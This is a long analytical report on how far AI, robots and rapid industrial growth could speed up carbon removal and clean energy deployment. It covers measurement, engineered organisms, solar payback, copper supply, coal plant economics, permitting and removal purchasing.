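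After that, the speed of removal depends on how quickly the sea exchanges gas with the air. Wind and waves typically exchange gas with about 4 metres of water a day, so oxygen in a surface layer 50 metres deep would come into balance with the air in about 12 days. CO2 takes roughly eight months because most of it turns into bicarbonate in seawater, so the water has to absorb about 20 times as much before it reaches balance. In some regions, currents carry the treated water into the deep ocean before then, and it might not return to the surface for centuries. AI could choose better places and seasons for the release, but nobody can speed up the exchange across a whole ocean.

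Eight months is short compared with the decades that trees or acidic subsoils need. Of these methods, ocean alkalinity could benefit most from an industrial explosion, because its main material limits are mineral supply, kilns and ships. Estimates of its potential range from under 1 Gt to 100 Gt a year, which mostly shows that it is poorly understood.

### Why measurement is a limit

Operators of direct air capture plants can meter the CO2 they pipe underground, but a farmer or ship's captain has no comparable way to measure removal. Forty tonnes of basalt is about 1% of the topsoil on a hectare. Researchers have to work out how much of that 1% has dissolved, even though the soil's natural calcium content may vary by more than that across the field. They then have to estimate losses in deep soil, rivers and the sea. Buma and colleagues' specialists put the measurement error at about 100%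 of the removal. If the true removal were a third of the claimed amount, a government could announce net zero while the planet kept warming.

AI has already reduced the cost of measurement. In *From Weather to Enhanced Weathering*, Munukutla, Oviedo and colleagues (2026) used models trained on decades of weather records to predict removal on 264 fields in Brazil and the United States. When they tested their system on fields whose samples it had not been trained on, its average error was 1.78 tonnes of CO2 per hectare a year, barely better than the 1.96 tonnes they got after scrambling the weather data. That error is almost as large as the best removal rates that Munir and colleagues report.

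Adding one soil sample per field nearly halved the system's typical error, from 2.18 to 1.13 tonnes. On the three fields with the most data, the system could have replaced 28 to 98% of the samples. Measurement makes up a third to over half of the cost of enhanced weathering, so this could save a lot of money. Some of the researchers work for Terradot, an enhanced weathering company, and the team chose the best of about a dozen versions using the same fields they tested it on, so the results may slightly overstate its accuracy.

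They blame the poor predictions for unsampled fields on a shortage of data. The same design worked well on natural weathering, where it had almost 200,000 examples instead of about 5,000, and they expect the industry to collect enough data within a few years. But more topsoil samples would not show what happens further down. If bicarbonate takes 50 years to reach the groundwater, a model trained on five years of data has no examples of it arriving.

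Simulations have a similar weakness. The University of Manchester's *Using AI To Accelerate Analysis Of The Effectiveness And Risks* (2025) describes plans to test removal methods in AI models that follow known physical laws, because field trials are slow and expensive. Such tests could rule out bad ideas early. But Edwards and colleagues point out that nobody has yet validated ocean models for the conditions that removal would create, and that only field trials can do so.

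### Organisms and machines that copy themselves

The most ambitious way around all these limits is to release organisms that multiply on their own and bind CO2 as they grow. The Roots of Progress suggests trees engineered to store more carbon, ocean bacteria that resist viruses and so sink more often, and more efficient photosynthesis. It also mentions enzymes that could capture CO2 in factory tanks without living cells. These ideas are speculative, and nobody has shown that any of them could remove even a million tonnes a year.

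A gram of bacteria that doubled every day would weigh more than a gigatonne after 50 days, but it would run out of light, nutrients or water long before then.

**Sunlight** would allow plants to take up about five times as much CO2 as a good crop does now. An average hectare receives about 63,000 gigajoules (GJ) of sunlight a year, and turning a tonne of CO2 into sugar stores about 11 GJ. A good crop stores 1% of the light, so it takes up 58 tonnes of CO2 per hectare a year. The theoretical maximum for plants is around 5%, or 290 tonnes, and plants that reached it could take up 1 Gt a year on about 3.5 million hectares. But a solar farm with panels over half its ground would generate about 1.75 million kWh per hectare a year, enough for today's direct air capture designs to remove some 875 tonnes. Where land is scarce, machines would therefore be a better choice than even perfect plants.

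**Nutrients** are a tighter limit for microbes. Ocean plankton contain about 16 atoms of nitrogen and one of phosphorus for every 106 of carbon. Binding 1 Gt of CO2 in plankton would take 48 million tonnes of nitrogen and 6.6 million tonnes of phosphorus. That is over 40% of the nitrogen and about a third of the phosphorus that farmers use as fertiliser each year. If the plankton sink for good, the nutrients are lost with them. Adding iron to the Southern Ocean would let plankton use nitrogen and phosphorus that are already there, and The Roots of Progress gives costs as low as $2 a tonne. But plankton elsewhere would then go without those nutrients, and Edwards and colleagues report that most estimates of ocean fertilisation's potential are only 0.1 to 1 Gt a year.

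**Water** matters more than nutrients for trees, because making wood takes few nutrients. Plants lose roughly 400 tonnes of water for each tonne of dry matter they make, so capturing 1 Gt of CO2 would take about 220 cubic kilometres of water. Rain could supply it in wet regions, but those are mostly forest or farmland already.

A larger problem is keeping the carbon out of the air. Natural processes remove more than 700 Gt of CO2 from the air each year, but almost all of that carbon returns when organisms breathe, rot or burn. The Roots of Progress argues that people need only increase this removal by a few percent, but faster growth helps only if something stops the decay. People could bury the plants, at about half a gigatonne of dry matter for each gigatonne of CO2, though this would again require machines. They could also engineer the organism to make a material that nothing can digest,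 but a mutant that spent its energy on growth instead would usually spread faster and replace the original.

Machines that copied themselves could avoid this if their designers prevented mutations, but they would still need energy and somewhere to put the carbon. Splitting CO2 into solid carbon and oxygen takes at least 2,500 kWh per tonne, 20 times the minimum for capturing it. Turning it into carbonate takes less energy but needs several tonnes of rock per tonne of CO2. Nobody knows how to design microscopic machines of this kind, so the realistic version is a robot factory that builds capture plants, and those would have the same limits as existing direct air capture.

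### How long safety trials would take

An organism that grew well without human help would be hard to remove once released. Large blooms can use up the oxygen in the water below and kill fish, and a successful strain could displace the plankton that marine animals eat. In the extreme case, the organism could keep binding CO2 until crops had too little to grow. Engineers could make the organism depend on a nutrient that only they supply, but a mutation might remove that dependence.

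Growing it in closed ponds would be safer, but operators would struggle to show with a trial that escapes are rare enough. If 300 ponds run for a year without an escape, the operators can be 95% confident only that there is less than one escape per 100 ponds a year. At 58 tonnes per hectare, removing 1 Gt would take 1.7 million ponds of 10 hectares each, so the trial would be consistent with up to 17,000 escapes a year. To show by trial alone that the ponds together would have fewer than one escape a year, the operators would need about 5 million pond-years without an escape, equivalent to running all 1.7 million ponds for three years.

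Robots could build many test ponds at once, and AI could design several independent safeguards and test each separately, which would require far fewer ponds. But neither could speed up the seasons, droughts and slow food-web changes that follow a release. Trials of trees would take even longer, because trees need years to flower and set seed. Moving from the laboratory to closed ponds and then to small releases would probably take at least a decade, even with excellent AI, unless governments accepted much more risk than they do now.

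## Building clean energy and replacing fossil equipment

Fossil fuels emit 38 Gt of CO2 each year. Ending those emissions requires building clean energy and retiring the equipment that burns coal, oil and gas. An automated industry would be very good at building, but retiring fossil equipment is harder because an existing power station is cheap to keep running.

### What the world builds now

The table shows what the world added in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of maximum output.

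| Technology | Added in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | just over 600 GW | up 12% |
| Wind | about 160 GW | up almost 40% |
| Batteries for the grid | almost 110 GW | up about 40% |
| Nuclear | 3 GW, offset by 3 GW of closures | no net growth |

A gigawatt of nuclear power generates about 7 TWh a year, while a gigawatt of solar panels generates only about 1 TWh because of nights and clouds. Even so, solar generation is growing much faster. It rose by 600 TWh in 2025 alone. The IEA counts 78 GW of reactors under construction, which would together produce about 570 TWh a year at the average running rate of 83.7% given in the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*.

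Most new clean power in 2025 met new demand. Clean generation grew by 887 TWh and electricity demand by 849 TWh, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Renewable energy sets global record* (2026). That left 38 TWh to replace fossil generation, which totals roughly 18,500 TWh a year. At that pace, replacing all of it would take almost 500 years.

In 2024, factories could make 1,100 to 1,350 GW of solar panels a year, more than twice what people installed, according to IEA figures in TaiyangNews' *IEA: Solar PV To Drive 80% Of Renewables Growth By 2030*. If they ran at full capacity and people installed every panel, clean generation would grow by about 1,500 TWh a year. If demand kept growing as it did in 2025, that would replace fossil power in about 28 years. Solar growth today therefore depends more on storage, grid connections, permits and whether anyone will pay for the electricity at midday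 than on manufacturing capacity.

A clean energy system would also have to power the cars, boilers and furnaces that now burn fuel directly. In the IEA's net-zero scenarios, the world uses roughly 75,000 TWh of electricity a year in 2050. Clean sources now supply about 13,000 TWh, so the gap is around 60,000 TWh. Filling it with solar alone would take about 60,000 GW of panels.

At the 2025 rate of 600 GW a year, installers would never finish, because panels last about 30 years and the fleet would level off at 18,000 GW. Even if panels never wore out, the job would take a century. If the installation rate doubled every two years, they would finish in just over ten years. In the final year they would be installing at a rate of about 21,000 GW a year, 35 times the 2025 rate.

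Doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year, but growth in solar installations has been slowing. PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity* reports that yearly additions grew by 85%, then 32%, then 12%, and that the trade body SolarPower Europe expected them to shrink in 2026. An automated industry would have to reverse this slowdown and sustain 41% growth for a decade.

### Energy payback

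Making a solar panel takes energy, much of it to purify silicon and smelt metal. Today's panels take about a year to generate as much energy as their manufacture used, a period called the energy payback time.

This puts a ceiling on how fast a solar industry could grow on its own power. If the payback time is T years and the owners devote a share f of their electricity to making more panels, the fleet grows at the rate

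g = f / T,

and doubles every 0.69 × T / f years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a payback time of one year and all the electricity going into new panels, the fleet doubles in about eight months. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer's essay on economic growth, gives the ceiling as 100% a year, which is the result if the owners install new panels only once a year. Both figures are far above the 30% that defines explosive growth.

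Binder's longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a payback time of 1.6 years when the whole supply chain of a solar-powered economy is included. The table compares this with the usual figure and with that of a much faster design.

| Payback time | Doubling time, all output reinvested | Doubling time, one-fifth reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 13 months | 5.4 years |
| 1 year | 8 months | 3.5 years |
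| 10 days | 1 week | 5 weeks |

The limit wouldn't matter at first, because existing power stations could supply the energy. Making 5,000 GW of panels in a year would take about 5,000 TWh, roughly a sixth of the world's current electricity use. The limit would matter more later. If panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, a fleet that doubles every two years uses 35% of its output to expand, which leaves about two-thirds to replace fossil fuels.

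Binder calculated the ten-day figure to find out how far better design could go. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors. The layer that absorbs light needs to be only a few hundred nanometres thick, so a panel built to last one year could consist of little more than that layer and some protective film. Binder estimates that such panels, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to make the whole system. When he includes the energy and time needed to build the factories, he estimates that the fleet could double in 16 days.

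Nobody has built anything like this at scale, and the design relies on a light-absorbing material, a perovskite tandem, that is still new to mass production. The calculation also covers only energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains, might be harder to make that quickly. But the design shows that today's payback time comes mostly from building panels to last. Energy payback probably won't stop a solar industry from doubling every year or two.

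### Copper and other minerals

A megawatt of solar uses about 2.8 tonnes of copper, according to a 2021 IEA estimate. The 60,000 GW fleet would therefore need about 170 million tonnes, before counting new grids and electric motors. Mines now produce 23 million tonnes a year. Known reserves are 980 million tonnes, and estimates of the total, including undiscovered deposits, are 5 or 6 billion tonnes. There is enough copper in the ground, but the ore is getting poorer and new mines take a long time to open.

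Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so a tonne of copper now takes 200 tonnes of rock instead of 50. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how far that percentage would fall if the economy grew several-fold using today's methods.

| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Rock per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
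| Twice today's | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.3 times today's |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals instead of forming copper minerals. Extracting them would take at least 100 times as much energy as extracting copper from copper minerals.

Binder argues that poorer ore would hardly slow growth, because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for new machines and buildings. In his model, if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed five times as much equipment per tonne, the economy's maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.78 a year. Manufacturers could also switch metals. For example, aluminium ore is plentiful, and an aluminium cable carries the same current as a copper one at half the weight, though it is thicker.

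Chile's record gives this argument some support. Ore grades there fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013, and the mines' energy use rose by 46%. But copper production also rose by about 30%, so energy use per tonne rose by only about 12%. Arndt and Philibert (2025) likewise conclude that better technology has let miners use poorer ore without large increases in energy use, and that copper reserves have kept growing as people looked for more.

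Silver supply is a bigger constraint for today's solar panels, which use roughly 10 milligrams per watt. Making 3,000 GW of them a year would take more silver than the world's mines produce. Manufacturers are already replacing silver with copper, and better engineering should speed up this kind of substitution.

Recycling would meet a smaller share of demand for metal in a fast-growing economy than in a slow-growing one. Columbia Business School (2026) reports that recycled material could meet up to 40% of demand for critical minerals by 2050. But if the stock of equipment doubles every two years, almost all the metal will be in machines too new to scrap.

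### How long a mine takes

The time it takes to open a mine is a better objection to Binder's case than ore quality. A copper mine takes an average of 17.9 years to go from discovery to production, and 29 years in the United States, according to the newsletter essay *What the Machine Eats*. The essay also cites S&P Global's count of 239 major copper discoveries since 1990, only 14 of them from the most recent decade. *Track 9*, a mining congress paper, puts the time at 15 to 20 years and cites an estimate that the world needs six new mines of the largest class every year until 2050.

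Construction usually takes only about three of those years. Exploration, engineering studies, finance and permits take the rest. AI could shorten the studies a great deal, and robots could drill many more test holes at once. Vespignani and Smyth (2024) describe AI as one possible way to raise mineral production, since miners can use it at every stage. They also cite IEA estimates that net zero would take $360 to 450 billion of investment in critical minerals between 2022 and 2030, about twice the amount expected. In an industrial explosion, metal prices would be high and would probably attract investment, so this shortfall matters more for the next few years than for the world Binder describes.

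Binder's model includes only short construction delays, because it assumes that a robot workforce could finish most structures in three to six months. If owners had to wait an average of two years between paying for a structure and using it, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48 a year, and the doubling time would rise from 10 to 17 months. This would slow growth significantly but would not prevent an industrial explosion.

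A solar build-out that doubled every two years would need about 60 million tonnes of copper a year by the end of the decade, more than twice what mines produce today. If new mines kept taking 18 years to develop, almost none of the extra copper could come from deposits discovered after the boom began. The build-out would have to rely on expanding existing mines, opening known deposits and replacing some copper with aluminium. All three seem feasible, but they would probably make the build-out slower and more expensive than in the model.

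Forethought's researchers argue more broadly that resource shortages have never capped economic growth because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. A reader replied that for most of history, populations lived at the limit of what their land could feed. The correction is fair, but metals differ from farmland in that people can reuse them and often replace one with another.

Oil is a tighter limit than metals. Binder estimates that building four times today's stock of machines and buildings with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil, so a fast-growing economy would have to stop relying on it anyway. He estimates that an all-electric economy could grow at a rate of at most 0.45 a year with solar and four hours of battery storage, or 0.50 with nuclear power. At either rate, the economy would double in about a year and a half.

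Construction delays reduce the growth rate of Binder's fossil economy by about a sixth, and a similar reduction would lengthen the solar economy's doubling time to 1.8 years. If its owners reinvested only half the surplus, the doubling time would be 3.7 years. Four hours of storage is also too little to run factories through a winter night. A doubling time of about two years is therefore a reasonable estimate if the economy reinvests nearly all its surplus, but optimistic otherwise.

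### Transformers and turbines

Some of the worst shortages today are in ordinary electrical equipment. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* that power infrastructure, electrical equipment and mineral processing hold back AI data centres more than chips do. Solar farms and capture plants need much of the same equipment.

Large transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it at the other end. In 2025 the IEA reported waits of up to four years for them, and two to three years for high-voltage cables. A transformer takes months to build, so buyers spend most of the wait in a queue. Few factories make the special steel for the core, and winding the coils takes skilled workers. Makers of gas turbines also have several years of orders to fill. They have been slow to expand, in part because an earlier boom collapsed in the 2000s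 and left them with factories they didn't need.

An automated industry should be good at ending these shortages. AI could standardise the designs, robots could wind the coils, and a new factory takes perhaps two years to build. The shortage of gas turbines also helps the climate by giving power companies a reason to choose solar and batteries. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, Chile and Australia installed enough large batteries in 2025 to move more than half of their new solar output to the evening.

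### How quickly robots would arrive

Much of this depends on how soon there are enough robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, examines what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

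Denain and Rivière first compare this with past emergencies. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime funding. Across their cases, the yearly growth factor during the emergency was 1.4 to 2.2 times what it had been before.

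The tightest limit on building humanoid robots is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers took the world's entire supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

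Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The IEA counted about 35 million people working in clean energy worldwide in 2023. If a robot that runs day and night does the work of four people, one year's production of 10 million robots could do more work than all of them. The supply of robots could therefore stop being the main limit on clean energy within three or four years of robots becoming capable enough, provided that other industries didn't outbid clean energy for them. This estimate assumes that people run the factories. If robots built other robots, the later years could go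 much faster, but the first two would still go mostly to building factories.

### How long fossil equipment lasts

Capital turnover is the rate at which owners retire and replace equipment. Typical equipment lifetimes range from about 15 years to more than a century.

| Equipment | Typical life | Share replaced each year |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and home boilers | 15–20 years | 5–7% |
| Ships | 25–30 years | 3–4% |
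| Gas power stations | 30–40 years | 2.5–3% |
| Coal power stations | 40–50 years | 2–2.5% |
| Steelworks and cement kilns | about 40 years | 2.5% |
| Buildings | 50–100 years or more | 1–2% |

Even if all new equipment were clean from tomorrow, old equipment would keep burning fuel until it wore out. People bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, around a quarter of all new cars, according to the IEA. With roughly 1.3 billion cars on the road and about 80 million sold each year, replacing them all would take about 16 years after the last petrol car was sold. Automated factories could cut this to five years by building 260 million cars a year, but millions of owners would have to give up cars that still worked.

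Some fossil equipment can be replaced when it is due for a major repair. A blast furnace, which makes iron with coal, needs a new lining every 15 to 20 years. The lining costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the owner can replace the furnace with cleaner equipment instead. Cement emissions are harder to eliminate because about 60% of a kiln's emissions come from the limestone itself, and switching to clean energy doesn't remove those. The owner would have to capture the CO2 or make a different kind of cement.

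Committed emissions are the CO2 that existing equipment will release if it runs for its normal life. A 1 GW coal plant emits about 5 million tonnes a year, so one with 30 years left has committed emissions of about 150 million tonnes. In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Dan Tong and colleagues calculated the committed emissions of the world's power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings. The total for equipment that existed in 2018 was 658 Gt, over half of it from power stations. Power stations planned or under construction would add 188 Gt.

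The IPCC's 2022 report gave almost the same totals, 660 Gt for existing equipment and 850 Gt with planned power stations. The existing equipment has since emitted some of that CO2, while newer plants and vehicles have added to the emissions still expected. At 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, 658 Gt would cause about 0.3°C of warming. Undoing it would take as much net removal as lowering warming from 1.8°C to 1.5°C.

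But the word "committed" is misleading. Tong and colleagues' estimates range from 226 to 1,479 Gt, depending on how long owners keep the equipment and how heavily they use it. Nothing physical prevents owners from closing a plant early, but they keep it open because it makes money.

### Closing a coal plant early

Suppose a company built a 1 GW coal plant ten years ago for $2 billion, and it could run for another 30 years. The company can't get the $2 billion back by closing the plant. Closing it would save only the running cost, which is mostly coal, wages and repairs. In this example, that cost is $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh, 1,000 kWh).

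The alternative is a new solar farm in a sunny place, with enough batteries to supply power almost round the clock. For each kilowatt of steady output, it needs about 6 kilowatts of panels and 17 kWh of batteries. Suppose these cost $5,000 together, need $80 of upkeep a year and deliver 8.5 MWh a year. The full cost per MWh is

(5,000 × a + 80) / 8.5,

where a is the yearly repayment on each dollar borrowed. For a 20-year loan at 7% interest, a is 0.094, so the solar power costs $65 per MWh. A new coal plant would cost about as much once its owner had paid for construction. But the old plant, at $40, is much cheaper than either, and its owner will keep it running.

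The new solar plant's full cost falls below the old coal plant's running cost when panels and batteries together cost less than about $2,750, a drop of 45%. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling of production, that drop would take a little under three doublings. A carbon price of $26 a tonne would make up the difference in cost immediately, because the coal plant emits about 0.95 tonnes of CO2 per MWh.

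Coal plants worldwide generate about 10,500 TWh a year and emit roughly 10 Gt of CO2. If the $25 gap applied to all of them, replacing them would cost about $260 billion a year. Capturing the same 10 Gt from the air would cost $1 trillion a year even at $100 a tonne. The replacement solar farms would need about 7,400 GW of panels, which today's factories could make in six years at full capacity. They would also need 21 billion kWh of batteries. Denain and Rivière put world battery production at 2 billion kWh a year, so existing factories could make all the equipment in about a decade if none of the batteries went to cars.

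Real costs would be higher, since many coal plants are in places with cloudy winters, where solar needs more panels, more storage, or wind and nuclear power to supplement it. If the coal company has paid off only a quarter of the $2 billion, closing the plant also leaves it with $1.5 billion of debt and no income to repay it. This is why owners and banks resist early closure even when it would benefit everyone else.

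### What very fast growth would change

Fast growth would raise interest rates, which could keep old fossil equipment in use for longer. Nobody would lend to a solar farm at 7% if a robot factory returned 40% a year. High rates make solar farms more expensive, because almost all their costs come at the start, but hardly affect a coal plant that already exists. The table repeats the example at higher rates.

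| Interest rate | Full cost of new solar with storage | Equipment price at which it beats the old coal plant |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $65 per MWh | $2,750 |
| 20% | $130 per MWh | $1,270 |
| 40% | $245 per MWh | $650 |

At 40% interest, the price of panels and batteries would have to fall by 87% before replacing the old plant made financial sense. Robots would lower that price, but they would also make coal cheaper to mine, so the price would have to fall by more than 87%.

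High interest rates do speed up turnover in another way, by making durability less valuable. A solar system that lasts 3 years is worth a quarter as much as one that lasts 20 at 7% interest, but almost two-thirds as much at 40%, because income ten years away then counts for little. Engineers would therefore design cheap, short-lived equipment, like Binder's one-year panels. At the higher rate, a three-year system would undercut the old coal plant at about $410. That price might be easier to reach than $650 for a 20-year system, because the three-year system could use less material.

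Equipment bought during the boom would then wear out within a few years, and each replacement could be cleaner. A coal-fired boiler designed to last three years has far smaller committed emissions than one designed to last 40. Few investors would build a conventional coal plant that took four years to finish and decades to pay for itself.

Growth would also shrink old equipment's share of the economy without reducing its emissions. After four doublings of total capacity, today's power stations would make up only a sixteenth of it, but a coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year would still warm the planet just as much.

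### More clean energy, but no less coal

Fossil power falls only if clean power grows by more than total demand. If s is the clean share of electricity, c is the yearly growth of clean generation and d is the growth of demand, the condition is

s × c > d.

Renewables supplied 33% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects their output to grow by a little more than 8% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026). That would increase total supply by about 2.7%, but demand is forecast to grow by 3.6%. Renewables are overtaking coal as the largest source of electricity, but fossil plants will still have to generate more in 2026 unless nuclear power fills the gap, which is unlikely.

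The condition would be much harder to meet in an industrial explosion. If demand doubled every two years, it would grow by 41% a year. Clean sources, including nuclear power, supply about 42% of electricity now, so they would have to almost double in the first year to keep fossil generation from rising. The required growth would fall as their share rose, reaching 51% a year at a share of 80%.

Cheap clean energy replaces fossil fuels where demand grows slowly enough. In 2025, electricity generation from fossil fuels fell by 56 TWh in China and by 52 TWh in India, where a strong monsoon helped. The IEA estimates that clean equipment installed since 2019 now avoids 3 Gt of CO2 a year, about 8% of global emissions. Yet the world used more of each fossil fuel (coal, oil and gas) in 2025 than in the year before. In the United States, where data centres accounted for half the growth in electricity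 use, coal use rose by 10%, partly because gas had become more expensive.

When electricity is scarce, there is good reason to keep every working power plant open, including the dirtiest. Robots could build solar farms fast enough to end the shortage eventually, and many coal plants would then close without any new law if electricity became cheap enough. Until then, closing them would require a carbon price, a payment to the owners or a government order.

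## Permits, payment and public consent

Robot factories could make power lines, turbines and capture plants far faster than today's industry does. The equipment's owners would still need permission to install it, and for many projects getting permission already takes longer than construction. Someone would also have to pay for the equipment that earns no revenue.

### A power line, a wind farm and a storage well

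SunZia is a 550-mile power line built to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers proposed it in 2006 and began construction in 2023. In the United States, a long line usually needs approval from each state it crosses, an environmental impact statement if it crosses federal land, and an easement (the right to use the land) from every landowner. SunZia's developers also had to move the route away from a missile range. Native American tribes sued over another stretch after crews had started work.

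US federal agencies took a median of a little over two years to complete an environmental impact statement in 2024, down from about three and a half years in the 2010s. Lawsuits can last longer. A study by the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, found that appeals-court challenges to environmental reviews ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency published its review. The agencies won about 80% of the cases, but lenders may not want to finance construction until a case is over.

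A wind farm on private land often avoids the federal review. Its main hurdles are county zoning and connection to the grid. By 2025, Columbia University's Sabin Center had counted 459 counties and towns with severe restrictions on renewable energy. Grid operators study how each new project would affect the network and what upgrades the project would require. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the median project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from connection request to operation, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Of the capacity that requested connection between 2000 and 2019, only about 13% was running by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn most of the rest.

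To get a permit for a CO2 storage well, a company must model where the gas will spread, find old wells that might leak, and set aside money for monitoring and repairs. The regulator then publishes a draft permit and takes public comments. After drilling the well, the company must test it and get a second approval before injecting CO2. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aims to decide on permits within two years, but some states now issue the permits themselves. North Dakota approved its first storage project in about eight months. Texas now issues permits too, and *As Texas Embraces Carbon Storage, a Black Community Questions the Risks* (Foxhall, 2026) describes residents in the east of the state who fear for their safety.

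The European Union gives governments a year to decide on a wind farm in areas they have chosen for fast approval, two years on land elsewhere, and 18 months to decide on a CO2 storage site. But these limits don't stop lawsuits. Porthos, a project to store CO2 under the North Sea near Rotterdam, waited about a year for a Dutch court to decide whether nitrogen pollution from its construction equipment was acceptable. SuedLink, a German power line of about 700 kilometres, was supposed to open in 2022. After protests, the government decided in 2015 to bury most of it, so engineers had to plan a new route. They now expect to finish the line in 2028.

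China is much faster. State Grid, the national grid company, started building a 3,300-kilometre line from Xinjiang to Anhui in 2016 and had it running by 2019. China also built about three-quarters of the wind power added worldwide in 2025. The oil company Sinopec took roughly a year to build a project that can inject up to a million tonnes of CO2 a year into an oil field. The state or village collectives own all the land, state companies build most of the large projects, and courts rarely stop them. Even so, the city of Lianyungang dropped plans for a nuclear fuel plant in 2016 after several days of street protests.

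### What AI could shorten

| Step in the United States | Typical time | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | just over 2 years | Write it in days, though wildlife surveys can take a year |
| Grid connection | about 5 years, including construction | Finish the studies in days |
| Storage permit | 2 years (federal target) | Do most of the modelling and checking |
| Comments and hearings | months | Summarise the evidence |
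| Challenge in an appeals court | about 4 years | Draft the arguments |

Software can greatly shorten grid connection studies. The grid operator for much of the American Midwest spent nearly two years on one set of studies, and software from the company Pearl Street reproduced the results in ten days. But people still have to build the new substation and decide who should pay for it.

Governments can also shorten paperwork through policy changes that don't require better AI. In April 2025 the US Interior Department announced that it would complete impact statements for some energy projects in about 28 days. The change covered coal, oil, gas and nuclear power but not wind and solar. Germany passed a law in 2022 that gives renewable energy priority over many competing interests, and in 2024 it approved about 14 GW of onshore wind, almost twice as much as the year before.

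Suppose a power line takes three years of engineering and paperwork, one year of wildlife surveys, two years of hearings and negotiations with landowners, four years in court and two years of construction. AI that did the engineering and paperwork instantly would cut the total from 12 years to nine. If robots also built the line in six months, the total would fall to seven and a half years, seven of which would go to surveys, hearings, negotiations and the court case.

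AI could make some of those disputes shorter or less likely. It could find routes that fewer people object to and negotiate with thousands of landowners at once. Cheap robot labour could make it affordable to bury every line, and a rich developer could offer generous compensation. But opponents would have AI too. A British service called Objector already sells AI-written objections to planning applications, and officials have to consider them.

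A public hearing takes time partly because residents need to hear the evidence, consult their neighbours and reply. Governments could replace the hearing with an AI system that predicted those replies, but residents would lose their chance to refuse the project. The time officials spend reading files also delays projects, but shortening it would not take away that chance.

### A pipeline across five states

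In 2021 Summit Carbon Solutions proposed about 2,500 miles of pipeline to collect CO2 from ethanol distilleries in five Midwestern states and bury it in North Dakota. Maize takes this CO2 out of the air, so storing it can count as removal. The full network could carry 18 million tonnes a year, about nine times the world's current novel removal, before subtracting emissions from growing and distilling the maize.

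Many landowners accepted Summit's payments, but others refused to let the pipeline cross their farms. Some feared a leak. In 2020 a CO2 pipeline burst near Satartia, Mississippi, and about 45 people needed hospital treatment. Others objected to a private company using eminent domain, the power to take land for a fair price without the owner's consent. South Dakota refused Summit a permit in 2023 and 2025, and banned eminent domain for CO2 pipelines.

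Summit has not cancelled the project, but it is abandoning two of its three storage areas in North Dakota and fighting in court over the third, according to KFGO's *Summit forfeits two CO2 storage permits in North Dakota* (2026). In October a judge there decided that state rules on where pipelines can go do not automatically override local zoning, as reported in KFGO's *Summit pipeline ruling in North Dakota called a win for local control* (2026). A rival company, Navigator, cancelled its 1,300-mile CO2 pipeline in 2023 after South Dakota refused it a permit.

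In Iowa, supporters of the Summit pipeline wanted hearings on changes to its route before the end of 2026, while opponents complained that the proposed schedule would interfere with the harvest (Times Republican, *Iowa Utilities Commission to decide on hearing dates for Summit pipeline changes*, 2026). AI could prepare both sides' evidence overnight, but farmers would still be busy with the harvest. Robots could harvest for them, which would resolve the scheduling conflict but not their objection to the pipeline.

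Local opposition doesn't explain every cancellation. In Louisiana, Air Products dropped a $4.5 billion complex that would have captured CO2, along with a pipeline planned near a primary school. Parents were relieved (Tesfaye and Syed, 2026, *Parents relieved after plans to build CO2 pipeline near elementary school*). The complex had faced strong opposition, but a project that size can also fail because its owner can't find enough customers.

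Direct air capture could avoid some of these fights. A pipeline from an Iowa distillery has to cross Iowa, but CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a company capturing it from the air can build its plant directly above a storage site in whichever place will accept it.

### Who buys removal today

Economists call CO2 removal a public good because everyone benefits from a cooler planet whether or not they pay. In *Policymaking and governance*, Lebling, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) conclude that governments therefore have to create demand for it. At the end of 2025, no G20 country had a legally binding target specifically for CO2 removal, though the EU had one for net removal by land.

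Most buyers of novel removal are companies that pay voluntarily. Buyers signed contracts for about 38 million tonnes in 2024 and 2025, and Microsoft accounted for 82% of it, according to *Voluntary demand for CDR* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026). Most of this removal is promised for the future, and suppliers received verified credits for only 1.9 million tonnes over the same two years.

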